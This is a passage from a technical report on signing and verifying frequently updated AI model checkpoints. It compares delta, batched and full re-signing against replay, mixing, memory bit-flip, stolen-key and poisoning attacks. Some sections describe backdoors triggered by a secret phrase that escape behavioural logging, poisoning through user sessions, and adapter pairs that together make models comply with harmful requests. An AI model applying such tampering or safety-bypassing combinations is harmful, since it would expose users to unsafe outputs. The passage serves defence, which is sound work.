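For the signer, an updated digest is as good as a freshly computed one if the old digest was correct and the record of changes is accurate. A serving machine, however, uses the digest to check whether its own copy of the model is intact, so the unchanged data matters as much as the changes.

Suppose a machine has verified the model (5, 2, 7, 1), and a memory fault then turns the 2 into a 3. The next update changes the third parameter from 7 to 8. The machine adjusts its stored digest for that change and gets the correct digest of (5, 2, 8, 1), which matches the signature. But the model in its memory is (5, 3, 8, 1). Hashing all four parameters would have revealed the fault.

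LtHash can also cause a false alarm. If the fault affects the parameter that the update replaces, the machine subtracts the digest of the faulty value from a total that includes the digest of the correct value. The result doesn't match the signature, even though the update has overwritten the faulty value and the model is now correct.

With a chunk tree, how much of the model gets checked depends on which chunks the update changes. To hash a changed chunk, the machine has to read all the parameters in it, including the unchanged ones. If a 1% update is scattered across every chunk, the machine therefore checks the whole model, which takes 70 seconds. An update to one of 80 layers takes 0.9 seconds but leaves the other 79 unchecked.

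A machine that receives only confined updates can check the rest of the model gradually. Hashing a sixth of the chunks in each 10-minute interval and comparing the results with the digests in its tree takes just under 12 seconds per interval and covers the whole model every hour. A fault could go unnoticed for up to an hour, as with a result digest in every sixth record, but the work is spread evenly. Unlike an LtHash total, which would show only that something was wrong, the tree also identifies the damaged chunk, so the machine can replace 1 MiB instead of fetching a full copy.

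## Signing checkpoints in batches

Full re-signing and delta signing both produce a signature for every update, or 144 a day in the example deployment. Gan and Ghodsi measured nine milliseconds per signature, so signing takes 1.3 seconds a day, while hashing the 144 states takes 2.8 hours. Batched checkpoint signing reduces the number of signatures, but it saves much computation only if it also reduces the hashing. The periodic form reduces both because it skips most states, while the tree form still hashes every state and saves only signatures.

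### Signing every k-th state

With k = 6, the signer hashes and signs one state an hour, and its daily hashing falls from 2.8 hours to 28 minutes. Each serving machine that verifies only the signed states saves the same amount of time. The periodic form also works when the model changes too often for full re-signing. If the example model changed every minute, a signer that handled every sixth state would have six minutes to do 70 seconds of work.

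The drawback is that the first five states of each hour never get a signature. Suppose an attacker alters a parameter in the second update, and the fourth update overwrites it. State 6 is correct and its signature verifies, so checking the signature doesn't reveal that the machines ran an altered model for 20 minutes.

If the altered parameter survives until state 6, the machine's digest won't match the signed one. The machine can then load a full copy of state 6, but it can't determine which earlier states were wrong.

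### One signature over many states

In the tree form, the signer ends each batch by publishing the signed root and an inclusion proof for each state. The table shows how a machine checks state 3 in a batch of eight.

| Step | What the machine computes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | digest of state 3 | its own copy of the parameters |
| 2 | digest covering states 3 and 4 | digest of state 4, from the proof |
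| 3 | digest covering states 1 to 4 | digest covering states 1 and 2, from the proof |
| 4 | root | digest covering states 5 to 8, from the proof |

The machine then checks the signature on the root. The proof is 96 bytes long. The first step takes 70 seconds, as it does in full re-signing, and the last three take almost no time.

The machine must also hash state 3 while it still has that state. In the example deployment, the root arrives 50 minutes after state 3, when the machine is already on state 8. The machine therefore has to hash each state while that state is in service and store the digest until the proof arrives.

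Wong and Lam (1999), in *Digital Signatures for Flows and Multicasts*, used such trees for data streams like live video, where receivers lose some packets and must verify the rest. They point out that a verifier can reuse digests it has already checked. After verifying state 3, the machine has a trusted digest covering states 5 to 8. To check state 6, it only needs to hash up the tree to that digest and compare the result, without checking the signature again.

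In Wong and Lam's tests on a 300 MHz computer, signing packets in batches of 16 instead of one at a time raised the signing rate from 79 to 1,090 packets per second and the verification rate from 1,960 to 7,030. The gain in signing was large because one signature took 12.7 milliseconds, over 100 times as long as hashing a 1,024-byte packet. For the example model, hashing takes nearly all the time, so batching 16 states would save 0.13 seconds out of 1,120.

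Wong and Lam also tested a simpler design, signing a list of all the digests in the batch. They preferred the tree because its proofs are shorter, which matters when each packet is about a kilobyte. A list of 144 model digests is only 4.6 KB, so an operator who batches a day's updates could sign the list instead of a tree. A tree becomes worthwhile when a batch has many thousands of items.

A leaf can be the digest of a complete file, the root of a chunk tree, or the digest of a delta record without a result digest. The signer can update a chunk tree with little computation when the changes are confined. With a delta record, the signer hashes for 2.1 seconds per update instead of 70, but the signature has the same weakness as any signed delta without a result digest.

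### Using an update before its signature arrives

If updates arrive at intervals of *T* and one signature covers *k* of them, the first update waits (*k* − 1)*T* for its signature, the second waits (*k* − 2)*T*, and the last doesn't wait. The waits add up to *k*(*k* − 1)*T*/2, so the mean is

mean wait = (*k* − 1)*T*/2

For six updates at 10-minute intervals, the waits are 50, 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 minutes, with a mean of 25. Hashing the last state adds 70 seconds to each wait.

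| Updates per signature | Signatures a day | Daily hashing, periodic form | Daily hashing, tree form | Mean wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 2.8 hours | 2.8 hours | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 48 | 56 minutes | 2.8 hours | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 6 | 24 | 28 minutes | 2.8 hours | 25 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 12 | 12 | 14 minutes | 2.8 hours | 55 minutes | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| 144 | 1 | 70 seconds | 2.8 hours | 11 hours 55 minutes | 23 hours 50 minutes |

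The operator can hold updates back until the signature arrives or use them immediately.

*Holding updates back* keeps the exposure window at zero but makes the model staler, which matters more for some services than others. In Tencent's test, a 20-minute delay reduced the time users spent browsing short videos, so a mean delay of 25 minutes would probably reduce it too. When the signature arrives, all six states become available at once, and the machines need only the last. The operator is then updating the service once an hour and might as well use the periodic form, since the tree form would hash five states that never enter service.

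*Using updates immediately* keeps the model current, but the machines run unsigned states for 50 minutes of every hour, because each of the first five states is used for its full 10 minutes before the batch is signed. An altered parameter can also carry over into later states. If an attacker is equally likely to tamper with any of the six updates and nothing overwrites the change, it stays in use for 25 minutes on average before the check detects it. The operator can then repair the model but can't take back the answers it has already given.

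The tree form makes the most sense when the operator uses updates immediately and wants a signed record of every state afterwards. If the check on state 6 fails, a machine that stored its digests can compare them with the signed ones and find the first wrong state.

A batch can also end after a fixed time instead of a fixed number of updates. Wong and Lam chose this for live streams because the number of packets per second varies, and a sender that waited for a full batch could delay a signature indefinitely. Similarly, if a trainer stops for maintenance after the fifth update, a signer that waits for the sixth leaves an unsigned state in service until training resumes. Closing the batch every hour limits the wait to an hour plus the time for hashing and signing.

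### Chains between signatures

Wong and Lam describe two older techniques in which one ordinary signature protects an entire stream. In the first, the sender works backwards from the last packet, attaches to each packet the digest of the next one, and then signs only the first packet. The receiver can verify every packet on arrival, so there is no exposure window. But the sender must know the whole stream in advance, which is possible for a stored film but not for a model whose next state depends on data that doesn't exist yet.

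The second technique works for live streams and uses one-time signatures, which take little computation but are safe only if each key signs a single message. Each packet contains the public key for the next one, and the sender uses its ordinary key only at the start. Wong and Lam object that this adds around 1,000 bytes per packet, and that with both techniques a receiver must have every earlier packet to verify a later one.

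Neither objection matters much for model updates. A thousand bytes are negligible beside a 4.2 GB delta, and a machine that applies deltas needs all the earlier ones anyway. A machine that fetches full checkpoints could skip the states it missed and download only their signed records, which total about 144 KB after a day offline. However, the technique replaces a signature that takes nine milliseconds, so it is useful only if the ordinary key is slow or expensive to use.

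A chain can also run in the other direction, with each record containing the digest of the one before it. A signature on the sixth record then covers all six. To verify state 3, a machine needs the third record and the three after it, which total a few hundred bytes. For short batches, this works as well as a tree, and it fixes the order of the states. If the first record of each batch contains the digest of the last record of the previous batch, the batches form one continuous history. As in the tree form, every state except the last has to wait for its signature.

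### The Merkle Weight Chain

Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, proposes a chain of this kind for models that firms use in decisions such as lending or insurance. An independent validator approves such a model once, and the chain is meant to show how the model has changed since. Nagaraj calls it the Merkle Weight Chain:

h₀ = Hash(W₀)

hₜ = Hash(Wₜ ‖ hₜ₋₁ ‖ Hash(Bₜ))

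Here Wₜ stands for the parameters after update *t*, Bₜ for the training data used in that update, and ‖ for joining pieces of data end to end. The structure has no tree, despite its name, so it offers no short inclusion proofs. It also requires the firm to hash every complete state.

Nagaraj tested the chain on a classifier with 24 parameters. After ten updates, he added 0.01 to the parameters of the third state and recalculated the chain. All eight digests from the third to the tenth changed. Any secure hash function would give this result, so the test confirms that the code follows the formula but doesn't show whether the method is practical for a large model.

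Nagaraj claims that a validator needs to verify only the last digest to certify the integrity of the whole history. The last digest commits the firm to one history, because the firm can't later find a different one that fits. But to check a history against that digest, the validator has to recalculate the chain from every complete state. In the example deployment, one day's states take up 20 TB and take 2.8 hours to hash. A year's states take up 7,400 TB and take 43 days. The same paper calls storing or transmitting all the states computationally infeasible, so the validator would have no way to check the history against the digest.

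Even checking a single old state is expensive. To connect state 5 to the last digest, the validator needs the complete parameters of every later state, because each step of the formula hashes them again. A small change would solve this:

hₜ = Hash(Hash(Wₜ) ‖ hₜ₋₁ ‖ Hash(Bₜ))

The validator could then recompute a year's chain from 52,560 pairs of digests (3.4 MB) and request parameters only for the states it inspects.

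Nagaraj's proof also assumes that the validator already has the genuine last digest. The formula involves no private key, so a firm that rewrites its history before reporting anything can calculate a new, consistent chain. It could also report one chain to the validator and serve customers a different model. Nagaraj's design sends the digests to an append-only record that the validator controls, which stops the firm from changing what it has already reported. The firm would still have to sign the digests to prove their origin to anyone else.

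### Logging when behaviour changes

Nagaraj considers it impractical to log every update and proposes logging only when the model's behaviour has changed enough. After each update, the firm runs the model on a fixed set of inputs and compares its output probabilities with those of the previous state using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical probabilities and grows as they move apart. The firm makes an entry when the total divergence since the last entry passes a threshold.

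In a simulation of 500 updates with a threshold of 0.005, a frozen model produced no entries, a slowly changing one produced 29 and a quickly changing one produced 128. Nagaraj measures behaviour because the size of a parameter change predicts its effect poorly. In another test on the small classifier, two changes of equal size in different directions produced divergences, one about 2.3 times as large as the other.

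As a signing rule, this amounts to the periodic form with a varying *k*, provided that the chain links only the logged states. The paper is unclear on this point. Its formula links each state to the one before it, which requires hashing every state, but its overall design computes digests only when it adds a log entry.

The running total can also miss steady drift. For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so a hundred equal steps in one direction produce about 10,000 times the divergence of a single step. If each step has a divergence of 0.000004, the running total after a hundred steps is 0.0004, less than a tenth of the threshold, but the divergence between the first and last states is about 0.04, eight times the threshold. Nagaraj acknowledges that the total doesn't bound the overall change, and a second version of the rule avoids the problem by comparing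 each state with the last logged one.

Neither version is a good way to detect tampering. An attacker can alter a model so that it misbehaves only when a secret phrase appears in the input, and its outputs on a fixed set of inputs without the phrase would show almost no change. The rule also sets no maximum time between signatures, so a model that changes slowly could run unsigned for weeks. An operator could use a behavioural threshold to trigger extra signatures, but should also sign at fixed intervals.

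### When the number of signatures matters

Cloud services that hold private keys usually charge for each signature and limit the number of requests per second. At an assumed price of one cent per signature, signing every update to the example model would cost $526 a year, and signing once an hour would cost $88. Few operators would accept a mean wait of 25 minutes to save $438 a year.

Batch signing can save money when an operator runs many models. Suppose an operator trains a separate adapter for each of 1,000 customers and updates them all every 10 minutes. At 0.56 GB each, the adapters take 280 seconds to hash, which fits into the interval. Signing them separately would take 144,000 signatures a day and cost $1,440. If the operator instead built one tree over the 1,000 digests in each round and signed its root, the signatures would cost $1.44 a day and each adapter would need a 320-byte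 proof. An adapter would wait only for the others in its round, not for later updates. Wong and Lam note that packets can likewise share a signature even if they belong to unrelated streams.

Fewer signatures can also allow stricter control of the key. An operator that signs once a day could keep the key offline and require two people to approve each signature. They would have no practical way to check the digests, but an intruder in the automated system could no longer get signatures on demand.

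### Entries in a transparency log

An operator who records each signature in a transparency log also has to wait for the log. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the redesigned version of its public log, Rekor, takes a few seconds to respond because it processes entries in batches. That wait is about 1% of a 10-minute interval. The batches use the tree form again, with one signed tree head covering entries from many signers. The response includes an inclusion proof, which the operator can store with the signature so that serving machines don't have to contact the log.

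Sigstore originally planned to move signers to version 2 automatically, but has since decided to keep version 1 as the default on its public service for the foreseeable future. Version 1 is in maintenance mode, and version 2 is in production for those who choose it.

Capacity is not a reason to log fewer updates. Rekor v2 uses Tessera, Google's library for building transparency logs. Google's *Tessera v1.0 is here* reports more than 10,000 new entries per second with ordinary file storage and 5,000 on Google's cloud. At the lower rate, one log could record an update every 10 minutes for each of three million models. By default, Tessera closes a batch after 256 entries or a quarter of a second and signs a new tree head every 10 seconds, according to the source code in Debian's *append_lifecycle.go*. Rekor's own settings may differ.

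An entry's position in the log doesn't always match the order of the updates. Tessera doesn't guarantee that entries within a batch are numbered in the order they arrived. Updates 10 minutes apart end up in different batches, but if a signer submits a backlog after an outage, its entries could be reordered. Rekor v2 also starts a new log each year, and a consistency proof can't connect two separate logs. Each signed record should therefore contain its own sequence number and the digest of the previous record.

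Version 2 no longer supplies a signed timestamp, so signers need a separate timestamp service. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes AICR, a software project that signs to version 2 by default and does not sign to it without a timestamp service. With Sigstore's default method, each signature would then depend on three outside services, for certificates, log entries and timestamps. Hourly signing would reduce the daily requests to each service from 144 to 24.

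NVIDIA switched because it wanted to detect signatures that someone else had made in AICR's name. On version 1, it had to scan everyone's entries, and the log grew about 50 times as fast as NVIDIA could read it. Version 2 can be read about 100 times as fast. An operator of a continuously updated model would benefit from the same monitoring, but would also have to compare each entry with its own records, since a forged entry would be hard to spot among 52,560 genuine ones a year.

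### Larger signatures and keys that run out

*Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, explains that most of Sigstore's software uses a single signature algorithm, ECDSA with the P-256 curve. The algorithm's signatures are 64 bytes long, but a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge them. Trail of Bits has helped make the algorithm configurable and has implemented two quantum-resistant ones, ML-DSA and LMS. Sigstore expects switching to such algorithms to break existing client software.

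ML-DSA signatures are between 2,420 and 4,627 bytes long. Signatures from SLH-DSA, the other quantum-resistant signature algorithm that NIST approved in 2024, can reach 49,856 bytes. Even at that size, signing every update for a year would produce 2.6 GB of signatures, less than a single uncompressed delta in the example deployment.

Signature size matters when an operator signs very small changes. Tencent's Ekko can apply a billion changes a second, each about 212 bytes, and even the shortest ML-DSA signature is more than 11 times that size. Instead of signing each change, a signer could put the changes into groups of 1,000, build a tree over the million groups that arrive in a second, and sign its root. Each 212 KB group would need a 640-byte proof, or 0.3% extra data, and servers could still fetch the groups in any order and verify them individually. Waiting for each one-second batch to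 end would add up to a second to Ekko's average delay of 2.4 seconds, and the signer would still have to hash every change.

LMS has a different limitation. It builds a Merkle tree over a fixed number of one-time keys and uses the root as the public key, so the key runs out when the signer has used them all. The table shows how long keys of three standard sizes would last.

| Signatures per key | Signing every update | Signing once an hour |
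|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 7 days | 43 days |
| 32,768 | 228 days | 3.7 years |
| 1,048,576 | 20 years | 120 years |

Batching helps with the two smaller key sizes, but an operator can also choose a larger key, which takes longer to generate and makes each signature slightly longer. Reusing a one-time key is a greater danger because it can let an attacker forge signatures. A signer restored from yesterday's backup would reuse up to 144 one-time keys, or 24 with hourly signing. To prevent this, the operator should keep the count of used keys in the hardware device that holds the private key, where restoring a backup can't reset it.

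## Attacks that valid signatures do not stop

An attacker who can't forge a signature can still choose which signed data a machine receives, alter the parameters after the check, steal the private key, or get the operator to sign something harmful. Software publishers faced most of these problems long before model operators did, and The Update Framework collects the standard defences. It divides signing among four main roles, which can use separate keys. Each role has a natural counterpart for a model.

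| Role | What it signs | Counterpart for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Root | the keys that the other roles may use | the same list, signed with an offline key |
| Targets | names, sizes and digests of files | the manifest or delta record |
| Snapshot | the current version of every file list | one record of the parameters, tokenizer, configuration and adapters that belong together |
| Timestamp | the digest of the current snapshot | a short-lived statement of the latest sequence number |

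Everything these roles sign has a version number and an expiry time.

### Replaying an old state

To carry out a replay, an attacker needs a copy of an old signed state and control of the storage or network that the machines fetch from. Clients defend against this by checking each state's version number against the last one they accepted.

A version check does not stop old files if the client lacks or ignores the last version number it accepted. AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists such a flaw in go-tuf, a program that implements The Update Framework. Some of its checks compared the new version number with a default of zero instead of the stored one, so every old file passed. A newly installed serving machine has no stored number, so an attacker could give it any state the operator ever signed. To prevent this, the operator can supply a recent number during installation or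 configure the machine to require an unexpired statement of the latest one.

Full re-signing and batched signing both need the counter to stop replays. Under delta signing, the base digest stops most replays because an old delta rarely fits the current state, but a machine that restarts from a full copy has no base to check the digest against. With periodic signing, the attacker often doesn't need a replay, because the machines accept unsigned states between signatures.

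The IETF's *A Firmware Manifest Information Model* (2021) requires an increasing sequence number and allows a timestamp to serve as one. With timestamps, a signer that restarts from a backup is unlikely to reuse a number. However, a machine that receives an update stamped 10:00 and then one stamped 10:20 can't determine whether it missed an update or the trainer skipped one, so delta signing still needs consecutive numbers or a base digest.

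An operator sometimes wants to return to an earlier model. Uptane's *exceptional operations* discusses this for cars, whose manufacturers may find the latest software less reliable than the previous version. By default, Uptane blocks the return with two counters, one for the signed metadata and one for the software image. The image counter stops an attacker who can sign new metadata from choosing an old image. A model operator could copy this by putting a second counter inside the model's folder and signing it with a separate key. To return to old parameters deliberately, the operator would then have to give them new counter values.

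### Withholding new states

Blocking updates takes even less access, because the attacker only has to interrupt the traffic or keep sending old files. The Update Framework's *Security* starts from the principle that trust should expire if nobody renews it.

Suppose the operator signs a statement of the latest sequence number with every update, and each statement is valid for 20 minutes. A serving machine receives the 10:00 statement, which refers to state 60, and an attacker then blocks all later updates and statements. When the statement expires at 10:20, the machine is two states behind. It can detect that something is wrong, but it can't tell whether the cause is an attack or an outage. The framework leaves the response to the software that uses it, which could try another source, raise an alarm and keep serving, or stop answering.

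The statement needs one signature and no hashing of the model, so even an operator who signs states once an hour can renew it every 10 minutes. The key has to be online, but a thief with only this key could do little more than hide newer states. The expiry time belongs in this separate statement, not in the permanent record of each state. Otherwise, an auditor would find a year's worth of expired records. The expiry check also depends on the machine's clock, so an attacker who turns the clock back can make an old statement look current. Spoczynski and Melara list such attacks on time sources as a threat.

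An attacker who deletes updates can delay machines with less effort under delta signing, because deleting a single delta forces every machine that hasn't applied it to wait for a full copy. Under full re-signing, deleting one state delays the machines by only ten minutes.

### Skipping or reordering deltas

An attacker who controls delivery can leave out one delta, such as the one that trained the model to refuse certain requests. If the signed records contain base digests and sequence numbers, the receiving machine rejects the next delta.

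Without those fields, reordering harms some forms of delta more than others. If two updates change a parameter from 5 to 4 and then to 6, applying replacement values in the wrong order leaves it at 4, while applying masks in either order gives 6.

Under full re-signing, a wrong sequence of updates can only cause delay, because the machine checks the hash of the resulting model before using it. In the periodic form, the wrong state can stay in service until the next signed state. In the tree form, an inclusion proof shows that a delta record belongs to the batch, but the machine must also check the record's position.

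### Mixing parts of different versions

Mixing is possible wherever a machine fetches parts separately, such as parameter files, a tokenizer and adapters. The framework's snapshot prevents it by listing the versions that are current together. Full re-signing prevents mixing without a snapshot, because one manifest covers the whole model. A delta record protects only the parts its result digest covers. If the digest covers only the parameters, an attacker can still supply last month's tokenizer.

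A recommender system like Monolith updates its embedding rows every minute and its dense parameters once a day, so it needs a snapshot, a short signed list of the current version of each. The operator could sign each part on its own schedule and sign the snapshot every minute. Without the snapshot, an attacker could combine today's rows with last year's dense network, and both signatures would verify.

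Versions can also mix without an attacker. Suppose four machines each hold a quarter of the example model, and each checks only its own quarter. If one machine is an update behind, all four checks still succeed, but together the machines run a mix of two versions that never existed as one model. To prevent this, the machines have to agree on one signed root before checking their quarters. The Update Framework addresses a related problem, where a client reads files while the publisher is replacing them. It has the publisher write each version under a new name and leave the old files in place.

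### Showing different histories to different machines

Someone with access to the signer could produce two versions of state 61 and send one to 99 machines and an altered one to the hundredth. Both would have valid signatures and the same sequence number. The framework's list of attacks does not include this one, and a machine that sees only its own updates cannot detect it under any of the three strategies. A dishonest operator could also give an auditor a different version from the one it sends to the machines.

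Two signed records with the same number but different digests prove that the signer issued both, so the machines can expose the split by comparing records. How long this evidence lasts depends on what the records contain. Under full re-signing, the hundredth machine can receive the altered state 61 at 10:10 and the common state 62 at 10:20, after which comparing current records no longer reveals the split.

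Base digests don't prevent this, because the attacker can sign a delta that leads from the altered state 61 to the common state 62. From state 63 on, all 100 machines receive identical records again. If each record instead contains the digest of the previous *record*, the histories can never rejoin. The machines can then detect the split by comparing only their latest 32-byte record digests, however long ago it happened.

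Machines can rely on a transparency log instead of comparing states with each other if they refuse any state without an inclusion proof. The attacker then has to log the altered state, where the operator can find it. A dishonest log provider can show different trees to different clients, so the machines should still compare signed tree heads.

### Between the check and the use

A signature check covers only the bytes that the machine reads during the check. If the serving software verifies a 140 GB file at 2 GB/s and then loads it at the same speed, it loads each byte 70 seconds after checking it. An attacker with write access to the storage can replace data in that gap, unless the machine hashes the data as it loads it.

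The parameters can still change in memory after verification. Spoczynski and Melara list malicious devices that access GPU memory directly and software bugs that let an attacker overwrite it. They also warn that a stored "verified" result can become stale. They propose hashing on the GPU, which shortens the time between verification and use but doesn't protect the parameters after they are hashed.

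*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated a Rowhammer attack, in which rapid access to some rows of memory flips bits in neighbouring rows. A single flipped bit cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56% to 80%. One flip can do this much damage because some bits change a number's value far more than others. In float16, for example, flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.01 into about 655.

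That attack assumed that the GPU's error correction was off, and NVIDIA recommends turning it on. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) flipped up to 23,500 times as many bits per gigabyte and altered data even with error correction on. Both attacks require the attacker to run code on the same GPU, and both experiments used workstation cards. The example model would more likely run on data-centre GPUs, many of which use a different kind of memory. An operator with dedicated machines also wouldn't run strangers' code on them.

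The strategies differ in how long a change to a parameter in memory survives. A machine that loads a complete new copy at every update replaces the altered value within 10 minutes. A machine that applies replacement values keeps the altered value until an update happens to overwrite that parameter. If each update changed a random 1% of the parameters, the altered value would last about 17 hours on average, but real updates tend to revisit the same positions, so many altered values would last much longer. With masks, even an update to the altered parameter doesn't repair it, because the mask flips only the bits that differ between the correct old and new values. A result digest exposes the alteration if the machine computes it from the parameters in memory, not from a file.

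*AttestLLM* (2025) describes repeated checks on randomly chosen layers of a language model while it runs on a user's device. If a serving machine checked four of 80 layers every 10 minutes, each round would have a 95% chance of missing an altered layer. A 95% chance of finding it would take 59 rounds, or almost 10 hours. Checking the layers in a fixed order would be certain to find it within 20 rounds, but random selection is better against an attacker who can restore the genuine values just before each layer's turn.

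### What hardware attestation adds

Hardware attestation lets a remote party check what a machine is running. As *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains, the hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch, and the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The software runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), whose memory the host operating system can't read or alter. NVIDIA's version also protects parameters in GPU memory and on the links between processors. An administrator or malicious program outside the TEE would then have no ordinary way to change the model after the check.

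A launch measurement doesn't automatically cover a model that arrives later, so each design has to add it:

- In *Attestable Audit* (2026), the measured server software hashes the loaded parameters and includes the digest in the signed evidence.
- In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), the measured software image contains the expected digests, and the loader checks the files against them. The example deployment would need 144 new images a day, each with a new measurement that every verifier has to learn.
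- In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the software hashes the parameters once at startup and reuses the digest for every answer. After the first in-place update, that digest would refer to a model that is no longer running.

For a model that keeps changing, it would be more practical to put the operator's public key and the rules for accepting updates in the image. The measured software could then verify each record, apply the update and report the current sequence number and digest.

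Attestation can also cover training. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) records the inputs, operation and outputs of tasks such as fine-tuning, with less than 11% overhead for common operations on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. If the environment that trains the model also measures the resulting checkpoint, an attacker can't alter it in storage before signing without causing a mismatch.

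All of this assumes that the hardware keeps its keys secret. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels, which leak secrets through timing or power use. The TEE.fail attack shows that the assumption can fail. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker with physical access can place a device between the processor and its memory and extract keys that undermine attestation on Intel, AMD and NVIDIA hardware. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) adds that the attacker must also compromise the operating system's kernel. This is a small risk for an operator with its own machines in a locked building, but a greater concern for an auditor who distrusts the operator, because the operator has physical access and controls the kernel.

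### A stolen signing key

Suppose the example operator numbers its states from midnight. A thief copies the private key at 08:35, just after state 51, and the operator finds out at 11:00, at state 66. The 15 states from 52 to 66 are now doubtful.

In principle, all the earlier states are suspect too, because the thief can sign an altered "state 51" and backdate it. An ordinary signature doesn't prove when it was made. To confirm that state 51 is genuine, a machine needs evidence from before 08:35, such as a log entry, a timestamp from a separate service, or the digest it stored when it accepted the state.

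The table shows how far a machine would have to go back, assuming hourly batches, a stored copy of every signed state under full re-signing, and a full copy of every 30th state under delta signing.

| Strategy | Latest state with a signature from before the theft | What the machine fetches | Training lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full re-signing | 51 | full copy, 140 GB | 2.5 hours |
| Delta signing | 51 | full copy of state 30 and 21 deltas, 228 GB | 2.5 hours |
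| Batched, either form | 48 | full copy, 140 GB | 3 hours |

In the tree form, states 49 to 51 existed before the theft, but the root that covers them dates from 09:00. Full re-signing does well here only because the operator stored every state, at 20 TB a day. With hourly copies, the operator would also have to go back to state 48. A machine that kept the masks it has applied since state 51 can take a shortcut back to that state by applying them again, which undoes them, and then checking the result digest. Replacement values can't be undone this way because they overwrite the old values.

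After a signing key is stolen, the operator needs to go back to an earlier state only if the thief may also have altered the trainer's parameters. If the thief had only the key, the trainer's current state is genuine. The operator signs it with a new key, and the machines hash their own copies and replace any that don't match. The operator doesn't need to rehash old states, because it can take their digests from its own trusted records and sign the whole list once.

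Machines also need a safe way to get the new key. Under The Update Framework, the offline root keys sign a new list of keys. If the root keys change, the list needs enough signatures from both the old and new root keys. A machine that was offline steps through every list it missed, in order.

When the timestamp or snapshot keys change, clients delete their stored timestamp and snapshot files, including the version numbers. This undoes a fast-forward attack, in which an attacker with stolen keys signs an update numbered one billion so that clients reject the genuine state 67 as old. A client that uses delta signing and accepts only the next number in the sequence would reject the jump.

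The framework forbids automated keys for any role that clients trust for the files they install. An operator who signs every 10 minutes can't realistically follow that rule, but can limit the damage from a stolen key by authorising the automated key for one day at a time and for parameter files only. A thief then couldn't replace the tokenizer or add code. The thief could still distribute any parameters, but if the operator also signed daily with an offline key, the machines would at least have a state to fall back on.

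### Harmful updates that the operator signs

The attacker with the least access may be an ordinary user. If a model learns from live use, as Composer does, a user might influence an update by supplying enough misleading sessions, without access to any key or file. Spoczynski and Melara note that checks on the model alone may not reveal poisoned data. They also list attacks that use the update mechanism to shift parameters gradually.

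All three strategies give the harmful model a valid signature, but they leave different evidence. If an operator has a signed record of every state and the data to rebuild them, a binary search can find the first bad state among a day's 144 in at most eight tests, provided that the fault persisted once it appeared. In the periodic form, the signatures narrow the search only to a particular hour.

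Parts that are safe separately can also cause harm when combined. *Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) tested pairs of adapters on three open models with two to eight billion parameters. The models stayed about as safe as before with either adapter alone, but with both they complied with at least 80% of the harmful requests in one standard test set. Combining either adapter with an unrelated one didn't have this effect, so testing a few random combinations would probably not expose the problem. A library of 10,000 adapters contains about 50 million pairs and many more groups of three.

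A signed list of permitted combinations helps against attacks that combine validly signed adapters, but separate signatures on the adapters don't. If each entry contains the digests of the base and of every adapter loaded with it, the machines can refuse any other combination, and the operator has to test only the combinations it serves. Updating an adapter changes its digest, so the operator must repeat the tests for every combination that includes that adapter.

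### Lineage attestation

A signed record can falsely state which model a new one came from. Shang, Li and colleagues test such claims in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* by examining the models themselves. Their method compares changes in the parameters with changes in the models' knowledge, measured with a set of probe inputs. If one model descends from the other, the two kinds of change should be consistent. The paper reports reliable results for classifiers, image-generating diffusion models and language models, including against attempts to evade the test.

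Lineage attestation is useful when an operator gets a base model or adapter from a supplier whose records it doesn't trust. A record with base and result digests is more precise and much simpler for linking an operator's own successive states. Lineage attestation also doesn't detect harmful content. A poisoned update to state 60 produces a genuine descendant of state 60, so the result should pass.

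In the table, full re-signing means signing a manifest of the whole model, delta signing means signing the five-field record, and batched signing means signing every hour while updates take effect immediately.

| Attack | Full re-signing | Delta signing | Batched checkpoint signing | Extra mechanism needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying an old state | not addressed | prevented on running machines, not addressed for full copies | not addressed | stored sequence number; expiry time for new machines |
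| Withholding new states | not addressed | not addressed | not addressed | short-lived statement of the latest number |
| Skipping or reordering deltas | prevented | prevented | detected later | for batches, base digest and sequence number in a signature on each delta |
| Mixing parts of versions | prevented | prevented for everything the result digest covers | detected later | one signed list of all parts |
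| Different histories | not addressed | not addressed | not addressed | links between records, plus comparison or a transparency log |
| Changes in memory after the check | not addressed, but the next full load replaces the data | detected later if the machine hashes its memory | detected later if the machine hashes its memory | repeated checks of memory; a TEE |
| Stolen signing key | not addressed | not addressed | not addressed | offline root key; independent evidence of signing times |
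| Poisoned training data | not addressed | not addressed | not addressed | tests before release; signed records of training data |
| Harmful adapter combinations | not addressed | not addressed | not addressed | signed list of tested combinations |

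## Cost and latency compared on the same deployments

Full re-signing and delta signing with result digests stop much the same attacks, so the choice between them often depends on cost and latency. The comparison below applies the same formulas to three deployments. Results are calculated unless marked as measured.

### The cost model

The table defines the inputs. The network rate is a new assumption, and the other figures for the example deployment are unchanged.

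| Symbol | Meaning | Example deployment | Nightly fine-tune | Hourly adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *S* | model size | 140 GB | 140 GB | 140 GB |
| *D* | delta size | 4.2 GB | 53 GB | 0.2 GB |
| *u* | updates a day | 144 | 1 | 24 |
| *k* | updates per signature in batched signing | 6 | 7 | 24 |
| *m* | serving machines | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| *h* | hashing rate | 2 GB/s | 2 GB/s | 2 GB/s |
| *n* | network rate of each machine | 1 GB/s | 1 GB/s | 1 GB/s |
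| *g* | updates that a returning machine missed | varies | varies | varies |

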